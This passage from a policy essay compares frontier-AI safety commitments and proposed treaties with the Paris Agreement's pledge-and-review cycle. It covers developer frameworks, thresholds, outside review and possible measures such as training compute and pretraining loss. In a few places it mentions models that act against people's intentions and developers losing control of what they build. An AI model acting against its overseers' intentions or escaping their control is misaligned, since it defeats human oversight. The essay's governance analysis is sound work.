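Opinions differ on how much Anthropic gave up. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the AI policy research centre GovAI, points out that the company did not lower any existing safeguard. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many close observers think the company broke its commitments, and that some now consider all such commitments worthless. These views are compatible, because Anthropic kept its safeguards on existing models but weakened its promise about future ones, and that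 promise matters more for a pledge cycle.

### Promises that depend on rivals

The other two leading developers had already made their promises partly conditional. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024, a few days before the Seoul summit.

| Developer | Since | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | February 2025 | Whether it adopts its own protocols may depend on other developers adopting similar ones |
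| OpenAI | April 2025 | If a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements" |
| Anthropic | February 2026 | On its recommendations for the industry, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally" |

OpenAI said that before using its exception, it would confirm that the risks had really changed and publicly announce that it was adjusting its requirements, and that it would keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Google DeepMind also tightened its framework in September 2025 by adding a threshold for models that could manipulate people on a large scale and extending its safety reviews to some models used only inside the company.

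Free-riding explains these clauses fairly well, since a developer that waits for better safeguards loses sales to those that don't. Unlike a country that cuts its emissions, the developer may also lose its influence over the technology if a less careful rival overtakes it. This was Anthropic's main argument for the change. But the argument is convenient for the company, and a rival can make the same argument.

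Anthropic's latest policy also contains promises that rivals can trigger. These promises depend on "highly capable" models, the company's term for models that can automate much of AI research.

- If Anthropic is clearly ahead, it will delay development until it can make a strong case that it has contained catastrophic risk.
- If it has strong evidence that every rival with such a model can make that case, it will match their safeguards and delay if it needs to.
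- If one rival introduces a much better safeguard at a reasonable cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

None of these promises requires a delay in the situation that worries the company most, where several developers are close together and some have weak safeguards. In that case, the company says only that it would strongly consider pausing. The promise to match all rivals also requires evidence that outsiders can seldom get. In the simulation by Sælen and colleagues, a willingness to match others' cuts achieved little when countries did not trust each other's reports. Developers currently have less reason to trust each other's safety claims than governments do to trust emissions inventories.

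### A threshold that moved as the models approached it

The threshold for automated AI research shows how hard these promises are to apply. One way to meet it is for AI to double the pace of AI progress. In Anthropic's example, developers normally triple both the computing power they use and the efficiency of their algorithms each year, for a combined ninefold gain. At twice that pace, they would make two years of progress in one, an 81-fold gain.

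As with Brazil's emissions baseline, this definition can matter more than the headline promise. Anthropic revised it in April 2026 and again in July. The July version covers a case in which AI tools offset a slowdown. Suppose progress would have dropped to a threefold gain without the tools, but they kept it at ninefold. Anthropic would not consider the threshold met, even though the tools made a dramatic difference, because the overall pace is unchanged and the threshold is meant to catch runaway acceleration.

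Outsiders then disagreed about whether Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed little catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that they had crossed the threshold.

METR published this on 5 November. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic told investors on 10 November that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. A document dated the day before had concluded that Anthropic's newest released model did not meet the threshold. Zinner points out that both can be true, since the document concerns a single model and the statement to investors concerns the direction of the company's research.

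At the end of that month, Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models so that its safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). It also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), describes the company's steps as voluntary and unilateral in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.

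Anthropic paused some of its work alone nine months after deciding that it could not promise to pause alone. The pause is better evidence of what its managers thought in November than of what the policy requires, and they can end it at any time.

OpenAI's framework also changed in response to events. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited a security incident involving Hugging Face (a site where developers share AI models) and early signs that a coming model, Astra, might reach the framework's "Critical" level for cyberattacks. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting the framework and that its new monitoring added about 20% to computing costs.

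Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach the Critical level. With the right tools, it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. At the end of September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to document the safety of a frontier model before they continue certain kinds of training. OpenAI's Seoul pledge now applied, and the company added requirements instead of removing them.

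AI developers routinely update their commitments between scheduled reviews, which most governments did not do when the Glasgow conference asked them to. A dangerous incident or a surprising test result gives a company an immediate reason to revise its policy, while a government gets no comparable signal about its emissions. But a company can also weaken its policy just as quickly.

### Reports and outside review

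AI governance's closest equivalent to the Paris Agreement's enhanced transparency framework is an OECD questionnaire on the Hiroshima code, a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI that the G7 countries agreed on in 2023. The OECD opened this reporting framework in February 2025. Companies answer the same questions on subjects such as how they identify risks, secure their models and label AI-generated content, and the OECD publishes the answers.

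Twenty organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, reported in the first round in spring 2025. The OECD asks them to update their answers every year, twice as often as parties to the Paris Agreement report. The common format lets readers compare companies on the same subjects. But the answers are mostly descriptions in the companies' own words, with few figures. The OECD does not check whether they are true, whereas experts review the Paris reports.

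Some companies go into more detail in their own reports. Under its current policy, Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering how its models could cause catastrophic harm, what safeguards it has and whether it thinks the benefits justify the remaining risk. If a model turns out to be significantly riskier than those already analysed, the company must publish a separate analysis within 30 days, even if only its own staff use the model.

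Anthropic must get an outside review of a report when the report covers a highly capable model and leaves out information that a safety researcher would need, or when the company's trustees request a review. Anthropic chooses the reviewer, with the trustees' approval, and excludes anyone with a financial interest in the company. The reviewer sees a nearly complete version of the report, has 30 days to comment and may publish any disagreements.

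METR's review goes further in one respect than anything in the Paris Agreement. Expert reviewers under the Agreement may not assess whether a country's target is adequate, but METR could question whether a company had crossed its own threshold, and did. METR also had access to extensive non-public data. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from the review, but METR could disclose whether Anthropic had removed any and whether the findings depended on it.

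The review appeared 16 weeks after the date of the models it assessed. That was much faster than the Paris reports but still slow for AI, since Anthropic released a stronger model four days later.

The main weakness is that Anthropic can change these rules itself. Its board could decide at its next meeting to make the reports less frequent, while a party to the Paris Agreement cannot excuse itself from reporting. No common review covers Anthropic's Risk Reports and the answers to the OECD, so nobody is responsible for assessing them together.

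### Two scientific bodies

AI has two international scientific assessments. At the first AI summit, in November 2023, countries commissioned a report on the state of the science of frontier AI, led by Bengio. An interim version appeared in May 2024, around the time of the Seoul summit. The first full *International AI Safety Report* followed in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. Two short updates came out in between, because the science was moving too fast for a yearly report. Around 30 countries have nominated experts to advise on the report.

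The UN General Assembly created the other body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025. Its 40 members serve as individuals, not as representatives of their governments, and must summarize the evidence each year without prescribing policy. The United States voted against appointing the members in February 2026, which may make the panel's findings easier to dismiss in the country where most frontier developers are based.

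The panel wrote its first report in three months and presented it in Geneva in July 2026, according to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026). The IPCC takes about seven years to complete a full assessment. Three months is long enough to summarise existing research on opportunities and risks, but not to commission much new work.

Even a fast review can lack clear evidence. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial of whether its models could help people with dangerous biology. The result was ambiguous, and Anthropic noted that by the time such studies finish, developers have released more powerful models. The company's own experts can at least test the next model before release, while members of a UN panel have to rely mainly on what developers choose to publish.

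The first global stocktake drew too little on evidence from developing countries, and AI governance has the same problem. Song Haitao, a member of the panel, said in Geneva that many developing countries lack the capacity to evaluate models, audit their safety or set standards, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report on the meeting. Without that capacity, they can't easily contribute evidence about the models. Song linked the gap to the uneven spread of computing infrastructure and frontier models.

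### Summits and the Global Dialogue

Governments have held AI summits six months to a year apart, first at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, then in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. The summits have no underlying treaty or permanent secretariat, so each host largely decides the agenda.

Subjects can easily disappear from the agenda between AI summits. In Seoul, countries aimed to develop proposals on severe AI risks with companies and researchers, for discussion before the Paris summit. The Paris statement contained no agreed thresholds for such risks, and nobody had to explain why. In the climate talks, an unsettled item at least returns to the next session's agenda.

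The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance has a firmer basis. The General Assembly established it by consensus in the same resolution that created the scientific panel, and it is open to every UN member. Its first session was in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. *Dialogue as Governance* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) reports that it drew more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 countries. The next session is in New York in May 2027.

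The Geneva session ended with calls for an inclusive, beneficial and collaborative system of global AI governance. Participants also wanted to move from abstract ethics to practical measures. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, asked that any future agreement put safety first, especially for children. No government made a commitment by joining these calls.

The participants did not agree on what they were there to govern. In EJIL: Talk!, three international lawyers compared the opening statements. The EU, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI to rest on international human rights law, but Japan, Türkiye and the Group of 77 and China did not mention human rights in theirs. The statements also contained very little about a forum that could stop AI development from threatening peace or security. The only recurring theme was universal access to AI technology, together with the ability to govern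 it, and the lawyers thought this could produce actual commitments.

Ten days after Geneva, China held its own high-level meeting on global AI governance in Shanghai and issued a statement in the chair's name (Xinhua, *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World AI Conference*, 2026). That autumn, other groups of countries produced the Dutch-led call for frontier AI controls and the Paris Declaration on AI safety. Governments have plenty of forums for discussing AI, but none that they all treat as the place to bring together the results of the others, as the parties to the Paris Agreement treat the CMA.

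### The missing links

The most basic missing part is a collective goal for AI safety that governments have agreed on. The Paris Agreement's temperature goal lets experts calculate an emissions gap for the stocktake to report. Without an agreed goal, the UN panel can describe AI's risks but can't tell governments how far they fall short. Anthropic's recommendations for the industry come closest to a common standard for frontier models, but they are one company's opinion. Wider access to AI has more support among governments, so a review cycle might form around access more easily than around safety.

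States also do not submit AI pledges in a common format. They usually sign a joint text with the same wording for everyone, which gives no state a particular task. The developers' frameworks are more specific, but they are hard to compare and cannot be added up like tonnes of carbon dioxide. OpenAI sorts dangerous capabilities into High and Critical, Google DeepMind uses "critical capability levels", and Anthropic has replaced most of its fixed safety levels with a requirement to make a convincing argument.

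The only progression rule is a very mild one in Anthropic's public roadmap. The company says it will try not to make a goal less ambitious simply because it cannot reach it. It has met at least one goal early. In February 2026 it promised to develop, by January 2027, a method for finding flaws in its safeguards that worked at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it finished in October, nearly three months ahead. The early finish could reflect good engineering or a cautious target, and the ratchet effect gives companies a reason to set cautious targets.

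A stricter rule would have been hard to apply to the February 2026 policy, in which Anthropic promised more reports and more outside review but withdrew its promise to pause. Anyone judging whether that was progression would have to weigh the added reporting and review against the withdrawn promise. The Paris Agreement's rule against weaker pledges is difficult to apply even when the pledges are percentages.

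Finally, no government has to respond to the science on AI. Parties to the Paris Agreement must explain how the stocktake informed their NDCs, but after the UN panel reported in July 2026, no state had to say what it would change. Companies have no such duty either. Anthropic's policy requires it to discuss in each Risk Report whether it has crossed a threshold and how its practices have changed since the last report, but does not require it to answer an outside reviewer who disagrees.

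A duty to respond to the panel's findings would place little burden on governments, and the General Assembly could ask for written replies before the Dialogue meets in New York. But the replies would be of limited use while states have no pledges to revise. A government could welcome the findings, describe its existing policies and do nothing more.

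## The case for and against Paris-style AI pledges

Governments have no national AI pledges to revise, so anyone who proposes a ratchet cycle for AI also has to propose an agreement to put it in. Several writers have proposed such agreements, and most borrow only part of the Paris design.

### What the proposals borrow

Ana Palacio (2026), in *What AI Governance Demands*, starts from a difference in speed. AI improves quickly, while laws, schools and public administrations adapt slowly. Palacio, a former Spanish foreign minister, wants an agreement that can keep up. She takes voluntary commitments, mutual pressure, reliable measurement and regular updates from the Paris Agreement. From nuclear treaties she takes testing, limits and verification, which she thinks governments need when they don't trust each other. Her "AI Paris Agreement" would contain:

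- common definitions of frontier models, and thresholds for closer scrutiny
- mandatory reports of incidents
- shared standards for evaluating models
- protection of model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model
- rules for using AI in sensitive sectors
- independent tests of systems that could endanger cybersecurity, biological safety, critical infrastructure or military decisions.

Technical bodies would regularly review and strengthen each part, and political bodies could impose consequences on those who ignored their commitments. This is much stricter than the Paris Agreement, whose compliance committee cannot punish anyone. Most of the list would also have to be the same for every country, since countries can't each set their own version of a common definition. Palacio mainly borrows regular revision from the Paris Agreement, and she leaves open which commitments each government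 would choose for itself.

*Towards A Global AI Governance Framework Through Lessons From The Paris Agreement* (2026), an abstract from the National University of Singapore, gives more room to national choice. It concludes from earlier research that imposing goals on states does not bring in more of them, and that leaving states entirely free to set their own goals does not produce results. It therefore proposes a hybrid that combines a Paris-style agreement with a layered structure that varies by domain. The agreement would start in phases, make allowances for developing countries and offer them technical help. Under such a structure, governments might set their own targets for AI in hospitals and schools but accept common rules for frontier models. Much would depend on which subjects they left to national targets and which they put under common rules.

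Harvard International Review's *Envisioning an AI Paris Agreement* argues that Paris-style pledges could attract broad participation. Kyoto's jointly negotiated targets probably discouraged some large emitters, including the United States, while the freedom to set their own targets helped bring more than 190 parties into the Paris Agreement. But the essay concedes that states can promise little and free-ride, and that they may avoid criticising others for fear of drawing attention to their own failures. It also concedes that the countries that contribute most to AI risk may not sign at all.

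According to the essay, most experts who compare the two fields would rather set up a scientific body like the IPCC than a treaty. The UN has since created its AI panel, so governments have taken up part of that more modest idea. The essay's remaining argument for a broad agreement is that it would show diplomacy is still possible. That is a reason to want some kind of agreement, but it does little to help choose between self-set pledges and common rules.

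### Frameworks with the details left for later

A framework convention is a treaty that sets general aims and duties and leaves the details to later agreements, called protocols. The UNFCCC is one. *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* (Villalobos and Maas, 2024) and *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024) propose a framework convention for AI.

Unlike in a pledge cycle, governments negotiate each protocol together, and its terms apply to those that join it. A new protocol can add a subject, but this design doesn't require the parties to revise existing protocols. The Kyoto Protocol to the UNFCCC, for example, set targets that went out of date. Governments can also combine the two designs, as they did by setting up the Paris pledges under the UNFCCC.

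Villalobos and Maas see a framework convention as a way for governments to act on what they already agree on while they wait for better evidence about the rest. Multilateral treaties are hard to amend, so a detailed one written in a hurry could lock in early mistakes for decades. But a framework's first duties tend to be vague, and its protocols slow to follow. The Kyoto Protocol took effect 11 years after the UNFCCC, and the Paris Agreement 22 years after it. The two-step design does not have to be slow, since the Montreal Protocol took effect only four months after its parent convention. Governments often choose a framework because they are deadlocked, and the same deadlock then delays the protocols.

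To avoid this, Villalobos and Maas would write detailed obligations into the convention wherever states already agree, for example on banning certain dangerous systems. The convention would also list the protocols that parties must negotiate, perhaps with deadlines. Deadlines may help less than Villalobos and Maas hope, since the parties to the Paris Agreement settled the rules of their follow-up dialogue a year late.

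Cass-Beggs and colleagues would start with a protocol on AI safety that sorts systems by the risk they pose to the global public.

| Assessed risk | Rule |
|---|---|
| Negligible | No common restrictions |
| Manageable | Developers and users need a licence that meets global standards |
| Tolerable | Only an international joint laboratory may develop and run the system |
| Unacceptable | Nobody may develop the system until safeguards reduce the risk |

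Politicians would decide how much risk to accept, and scientists would judge how much risk a system poses. If tests showed that a type of model was more dangerous than expected, it could move to a stricter tier without any government revising its pledge. Cass-Beggs and colleagues compare this with nuclear power, where regulators typically require the chance of severe core damage to be below one in 10,000 a year. Nobody can estimate the risk from an AI model that precisely yet, so Cass-Beggs and colleagues suggest relying on the most cautious of the reasonable estimates. This could put many models in the strict tiers and would probably bring objections from the governments whose companies built them.

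### When one failure is enough

Emissions add up, so one country's extra cuts can make up for another's failure to cut. Suppose three countries each emit 100 tonnes and their combined target is 240. If one refuses to cut, the other two can still meet the target by cutting 30 tonnes each.

Catastrophic risk from AI leaves less room for one participant to do nothing. Suppose three developers each have a 2% chance of causing a disaster, and governments want the total risk to be below 1%. If one developer does nothing, the other two can't meet the goal even by reducing their own risk to zero. A collective review like the global stocktake could report that most developers had improved without identifying the one that kept the total risk above 1%.

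A ratchet also starts with weak pledges, and serious harm could occur before they are strengthened. The think tank Strategic Foresight Group had this problem in mind when it proposed a global compact on extreme AI risks in July 2026, according to Founding Fuel's *Why AI needs a new safety architecture*. Aviation became safer after accidents, and financial oversight became stronger after crises, but some AI failures might not allow a second attempt. Villalobos and Maas have a similar worry about their own proposal. They think AI's global risks may be more immediate or harder to repair than those of climate change, and they question whether the world can safely begin with vague duties.

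A supporter of pledges can answer this with a binding floor, a minimum obligation that applies to every party regardless of its pledge. The floor might oblige every state to require independent tests before a company releases a frontier model, and states could then pledge to do more. Palacio's tests and limits could serve as such a floor.

Josephine Schwab, a researcher in AI governance, has suggested something similar on the EA Forum, a discussion site. She would legally require models to meet specific capability benchmarks before release. She thinks the Montreal Protocol worked because scientists gave policymakers specific, measurable indicators. She accepts that benchmarks are difficult to set when models change so fast. A check before release would also not prevent harm caused by a model during training or while only its developer was using it.

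A common minimum would meet much of the objection to self-set pledges, but governments would have to negotiate it together, which pledges were supposed to avoid, and some would refuse it or try to lower it. Self-set pledges alone are easier to justify for harms such as fraud or biased decisions, where one country's failure does limited damage and others can learn from it.

### Gaining from a rival's restraint

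A country that free-rides on climate policy saves money, but one that free-rides in an AI race might also gain a lasting advantage over the countries that hold back. *Why AGI is not like climate change* (2025) models this problem as a two-player game. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.) The numbers rank the outcomes for the player choosing the row, from 1 (worst) to 4 (best).

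| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 1 |
| Race | 4 | 2 |

In this prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by racing whatever the rival does, so both race and get a payoff of 2, although each would get 3 if both held back. The essay ranks mutual restraint as the best outcome for humanity and a race by both players as the worst.

Fishing and climate policy start with the same incentives, according to the essay, but these change over time. Nobody profits from an overfished sea, and countries that meet repeatedly can punish those that cheat. These corrections may not happen with AI. A leader can use its advantage to extend it, outsiders can't easily see how far a rival has got, and the first to succeed might end the contest before a second round. Pledge cycles depend on later rounds, and a government that expects to win before the next review has little reason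 to worry about its reputation at that review.

The comparison overstates the success of climate policy, where ten years of meetings have not increased the pace of pledged cuts. Cheaper technology has helped more, as Hale's theory would suggest, and cheaper safeguards might do the same for AI. If the monitoring that added about 20% to OpenAI's computing costs added only 2%, a company would give up much less by adopting it. But cheaper monitoring would not help when the only safe option is to delay a model.

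The essay also gives a good counterargument to its own case. Whoever races may lose control of the system it builds, and then the prize is worth nothing. If we treat the rankings as amounts, and the racer keeps control with probability *q*, then racing against a rival that holds back is worth

4*q* + 1 × (1 − *q*) = 1 + 3*q*

Holding back is worth 3, so racing is better only if *q* is above two-thirds. Below that, each player does best to hold back as long as the other does too, but it will still race if it expects the other to race, because 2 is better than 1. Each therefore needs to trust the other to hold back, and reports and inspections can help build that trust. Trust also made pledges rise in the simulation by Sælen and colleagues.

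Players decide whether to race based on how likely they think they are to keep control. A government that thinks its engineers have an 80% chance of keeping control will race even if the true figure is 30%. The essay therefore calls for public demonstrations of how powerful models fail, and for ways to monitor computing power so that each side can tell whether the other is racing.

Nuclear weapons created some of the same incentives, yet states agreed on test bans and a non-proliferation treaty. According to the essay, AI lacks several of the conditions that helped. A country can retaliate after a nuclear attack but may have no equivalent response after losing a race to superintelligence. Nuclear tests also leave traces that other countries can detect, while a company can train a model inside an ordinary-looking data centre.

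*International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, a paper from Oxford University, nevertheless takes nuclear non-proliferation as its starting point. It considers national standards a promising way to govern how people use AI, but less viable when competition pushes everyone to lower them. For powerful technologies with military uses, it finds that the only multilateral approach with a strong record is to limit who has the technology and agree on norms for its use. This would do more to stop new countries from joining a race than to slow the ones already in it. The paper also considers verified limits on development and use, which would address more of the risks but be harder to achieve.

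### Leading states that stay out or leave

Perlo blames the US failure to ratify Kyoto on negotiators who were too optimistic about American politics. Because the Protocol exempted China, US politicians concluded that they would be limiting their own economy while China could burn coal without restriction. The grievance persisted in 2023, when the House of Representatives voted unanimously for a bill against China's status as a developing country. An AI treaty that gave the two countries different duties could meet the same resistance, even if both presidents had signed it.

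Chatham House (2026) doubts that governments will reach a lasting agreement on AI before a disaster occurs. They have more often created such regimes afterward, as they did for nuclear safety after Chernobyl and for banking after the 2008 crisis. In its view, the United States has no incentive to restrain its AI industry through a treaty when it can regulate at home, and China objects to verification.

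That assessment dates from March 2026. Six months later, the United States and China agreed on a channel for AI safety, which eases the deadlock somewhat but doesn't require either country to limit a model or admit an inspector.

Schwab proposes deterring countries from leaving. She points out that leaving the Paris Agreement carried no penalty, whereas the Montreal Protocol included trade measures against countries outside it. An AI treaty could link membership to market access or to liability for damage. Villalobos and Maas also suggest making some benefits of AI conditional on compliance, as the nuclear non-proliferation regime does with civilian technology.

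This would probably work on a medium-sized country that buys most of its AI from abroad. It would be harder to use against the United States, because countries that shut out American models would lose some of the best ones available. The EU market is large enough that companies have a reason to follow EU rules even if their own government stays out of the treaty. But heavy penalties for leaving can make a wary government less likely to join, and the Paris Agreement was acceptable partly because it was easy to leave.

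Another answer is to have a text ready for when the politics change. Chatham House calls this an "off-the-shelf" agreement. The United States had a complete draft of limits on hydrofluorocarbons, a group of powerful greenhouse gases, years before the parties to the Montreal Protocol agreed to phase them down in Kigali in 2016. With AI, this plan relies on a first crisis serious enough to change minds but small enough to recover from.

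### Few builders and many users

Broad participation matters in climate policy because nearly every country has emissions to cut. Frontier AI is different because, as Perlo notes, a few nations, mainly the United States and China, control the most advanced computing resources. He thinks India, Russia and Brazil are unlikely ever to matter as much in AI as they do in emissions.

Harstad's model of climate bargaining shows why this weakens the case for self-set pledges. Suppose only three countries matter, and the benefit and cost terms are both 1, as in the earlier example. If the three bargain jointly, each pledges 2, for a total of 6. If they set their own pledges and give each other's interests half the weight of their own, each pledges 1, for a total of 3. In either case, none of them gains by leaving. Self-set pledges therefore halve the total without attracting any more countries. The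 model leaves out any advantage from winning a race, so it is little help in predicting whether the three would bargain at all.

There are still good reasons to include the other countries. Palacio points out that AI is more diffuse than nuclear technology and spreads easily once its capabilities are in software. A country with no frontier developer today may have one later, or may host data centres for another country's developer. She also thinks an agreement would lack legitimacy if it looked like a European project, an American instrument or an alliance against China.

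Chesterman and Hall (2026), in *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, make a similar case for an international AI agency. They were responding to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who had called for a US-led forum on 2 July 2026. They argue that AI is too important to leave to a handful of companies or a few powerful states. Villalobos and Maas warn that otherwise the United States and its allies might agree on one treaty about model safety, and China might lead excluded countries into another about sharing AI's benefits.

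Not every commitment has to be self-set, and the rules could vary by domain, as the Singapore proposal suggests. Many governments could pledge to report incidents, train evaluators or check the AI their own ministries use, and could reasonably choose different targets. The few that host frontier developers could negotiate common limits on training and release among themselves, and the others could take part in the review.

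### Common limits and how to change them

Some draft agreements set the same limits for everyone instead of using pledges. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals of this kind. Most apply to models trained with more than a certain amount of computation, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs. The proposed thresholds range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold difference.

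Computing thresholds go out of date, so one of the drafts in the review would have the parties meet in Geneva at least once a year to reconsider the threshold. Two other researchers want it revised as often as every couple of months.

Scholefield and colleagues propose a "conditional" treaty, under which development above the threshold may continue only if audits show that the risk is acceptable. Government AI safety institutes would set and revise the threshold, test models during development and decide when a risk was too high. The state concerned would then have to make sure the developer paused.

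Letting technical institutes set the numbers would avoid a new round of diplomacy for each update. But the proposal has no fixed review date and no rule for what happens when institutes disagree. They probably would, because an institute may get full access only to models built in its own country. The US institute would then judge American companies, a Chinese institute would judge Chinese companies, and each government would have to trust the other's results.

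*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published online with the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is far stricter. It aims to prevent superintelligence, which it defines as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. States would ban all training above 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the level at which EU law classes a model as posing systemic risk. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval from a new international agency. The draft is offered as an illustration, and its numbers as guesses.

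Its update clause is the fastest of the three. Suppose researchers find a way to train a dangerous model with a tenth of the usual computation. If waiting would be a security risk, the head of the agency can cut the limit to 10²³ FLOP the same day. The new limit expires after 30 days unless a council of 15 states approves it. The council has 24 hours to seek consensus and then decides by majority. Ten members make a quorum, so six votes could be enough to approve it.

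| | Cass-Beggs and colleagues | Scholefield and colleagues | *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who changes the limits | A political council, on scientific advice | AI safety institutes | The agency's head in an emergency, then the council |
| What prompts a change | Continuous reassessment of risk | New research and evaluations | Tests of permitted models, or a sudden danger |
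| Changes to the main treaty text | The council decides on changes to the protocol | No procedure given | All parties must accept, or none object within 90 days of a council recommendation |
| Scheduled political review | None given | None given | Every three years |

These clauses work more like the Montreal Protocol's adjustments than the Paris cycle, because the limits can change without new ratifications or national pledges. They also have no equivalent of progression. Cass-Beggs and colleagues expect restrictions to loosen if safety research goes well, and the superintelligence draft lets its council approve exceptions for uses such as medical technology. That flexibility suits AI, where a precaution that seems necessary one year may prove pointless the next, but it also gives companies and their governments a reason to lobby for looser limits and exceptions.

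Faster procedures require states to give up more authority. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would have seats on the draft treaty's council but no veto, so the United States or China could lose a vote on what its own companies may train. Neither is likely to accept that, but giving them a veto would let them block the emergency changes the clause is meant to allow.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* also takes Schwab's idea of exit costs close to its limit. The treaty would have no end date. A state that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice and, during that time, hand over or disable every cluster of AI chips more powerful than 16 NVIDIA H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Afterwards, other states could still attack its data centres if they had credible evidence that it was trying to build superintelligence. These terms might persuade a small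 country to stay, but a nuclear-armed one could keep its chips and dare the others to act.

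## What an AI stocktake would measure and how fast it would have to run

Whether governments set their own AI pledges or negotiate common limits, reviewers need something to measure. Climate reviewers can add up tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent and compare the total with a temperature goal. No measure of AI risk works nearly as well, and some of the best ones go out of date within a year.

### Looking for a unit

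A useful unit would let reviewers add pledges together, check them from outside and notice when somebody games them.

| Candidate | Can reviewers sum it? | Can they check it? | How could someone game it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Yes, but the total says little about danger | Fairly well, since large clusters of chips are hard to hide | Move computing into a stage that doesn't count |
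| Pretraining loss | No | Only with access to the model | Worsen the score without weakening the model |
| Evaluation results | No | By repeating the tests | Choose easy tests or train for them |
| Safeguards by capability level | As a share of models | Their existence easily, their strength only by attacking them | Redefine the levels |
| Incident reports | As a count | Partly, if victims or staff speak up | Report less |
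| Security standards | As a share of sites | By audit | Keep copies of a model at sites outside the audit |
| Division of computing power | Within one developer | With an auditor inside the company | Relabel research as something else |

Most treaty proposals use training compute, the computation that goes into training a model, as their measure. Scholefield and colleagues explain that it is appealing because chips are physical objects from a concentrated supply chain, so outsiders can detect and count them, and because models trained with more compute tend to be more capable. But a thousand models trained with 10²³ FLOP each are probably much less dangerous than one trained with 10²⁶ FLOP, even though the total compute is the same. Researchers also disagree about whether to count only pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text, or the later stages too.

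In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), suggests that developers compare pretraining loss, a measure that is closer to what a model can do. It measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. Developers would promise not to go below a first limit until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, and further limits would follow. This resembles a ratchet cycle, except that progress in safety research, rather than a date, would start the next round.

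Developers' figures are not directly comparable, as Davidmanheim (2026) pointed out the same day in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*. Models read text in pieces called tokens, and Anthropic's models split it into more tokens than OpenAI's. Suppose one model splits a passage into 100 tokens with an average loss of 0.9, and another splits it into 150 with an average loss of 0.6. Both have a total loss of 90, so they predict the passage equally well, but the second looks much closer to a limit set per token.

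A shared set of test texts and a common way of counting could fix that, but other problems are harder. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but notes that it does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns to solve problems and write code. According to Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 all had a loss of about 0.90 but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, about 0.876, and scored 137. A rule that blocked models with a loss below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model.

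Loss is also easy to game. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a model that can never write the letter Z. It gives zero probability to any text containing a Z, so its score is infinitely bad, however capable it is otherwise. According to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, also warned that limiting only pretraining could push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. Larsen and colleagues would still welcome the limit, because developers could amend it as auditors found loopholes.

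Evaluation results measure danger more directly but are harder to interpret. Scholefield and colleagues note that a small change to the wording of a test can change the result considerably. A model that fails a test for a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous, since it may answer questions about biology and still be unable to guide a beginner through laboratory work. A promise to test every model is easier for a government to keep and for reviewers to check than a promise that no model will score above a certain level.

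The other candidates, incident counts and security audits, are useful as evidence but make poor totals. A country that reports 40 incidents a year may have more dangerous AI than one that reports four, or it may just have better reporting, and a pledge to reduce the number would reward countries for not reporting. Security depends on the weakest site, so if a developer stores a model in ten data centres and nine pass an audit, a thief could still steal it from the tenth.

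In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that developers disclose how they divide their computing power and that independent auditors verify the figures. In their example, a developer uses 64% for research that makes models more capable and 19% for serving customers. They model a cap of 15% on the research share. The cap is perhaps the nearest thing to a carbon budget, but it has the same weakness as a climate target set per unit of economic output, because the total can grow while the share stays fixed. If a developer cuts its research share from 64% to 15% and its total computing power triples every year, its research will use as much computing power as it did before the cut within about 16 months.

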